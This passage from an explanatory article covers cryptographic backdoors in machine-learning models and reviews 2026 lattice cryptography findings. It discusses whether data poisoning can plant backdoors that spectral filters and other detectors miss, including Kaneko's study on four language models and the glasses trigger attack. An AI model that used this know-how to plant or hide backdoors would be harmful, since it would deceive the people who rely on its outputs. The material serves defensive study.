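In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released results about lattices, including a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices that cryptographers had thought harder. The extra regularity of these lattices makes encryption faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026)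 reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and the group regards other results in the release as evidence for their security. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof relies on general, unstructured lattice problems, so the new algorithm doesn't undermine it. The group also mentions faster attacks on structured lattices that followed from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an older assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

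On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said that the US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not among them. If a signature backdoor uses an affected method, its signatures might become forgeable. An attacker could switch to another signature method, because the proof works with any secure one. Neither announcement addresses the planted clique problem. All of these guarantees still depend on unproved assumptions.

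### Can poisoned data hide a backdoor this well?

Goldwasser and colleagues thought a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, and cited spectral filters as a reason. But those filters had already missed most of the poisoned photographs in Wenger and colleagues' study and most of the poisoned files in Severi and colleagues' study, so they are a weak reason to expect detection in practice.

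In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks that work through false labels. Kaneko argues that if a model learns a trigger from m labelled examples, the trigger is learnable from m examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and obtain a working trigger detector. An attacker therefore cannot teach a model a trigger whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found that both sides could learn a backdoor based on a simple secret rule, but neither could learn one based on a cryptographically hard rule.

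The proof does not cover attackers who craft the training inputs, as Dao and colleagues do with correctly labelled photographs. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. For the glasses attack, the defender would need 57 photographs known to contain the right glasses, along with ordinary ones for comparison. The defender might collect these from camera logs after a series of break-ins, but would have none before the first break-in.
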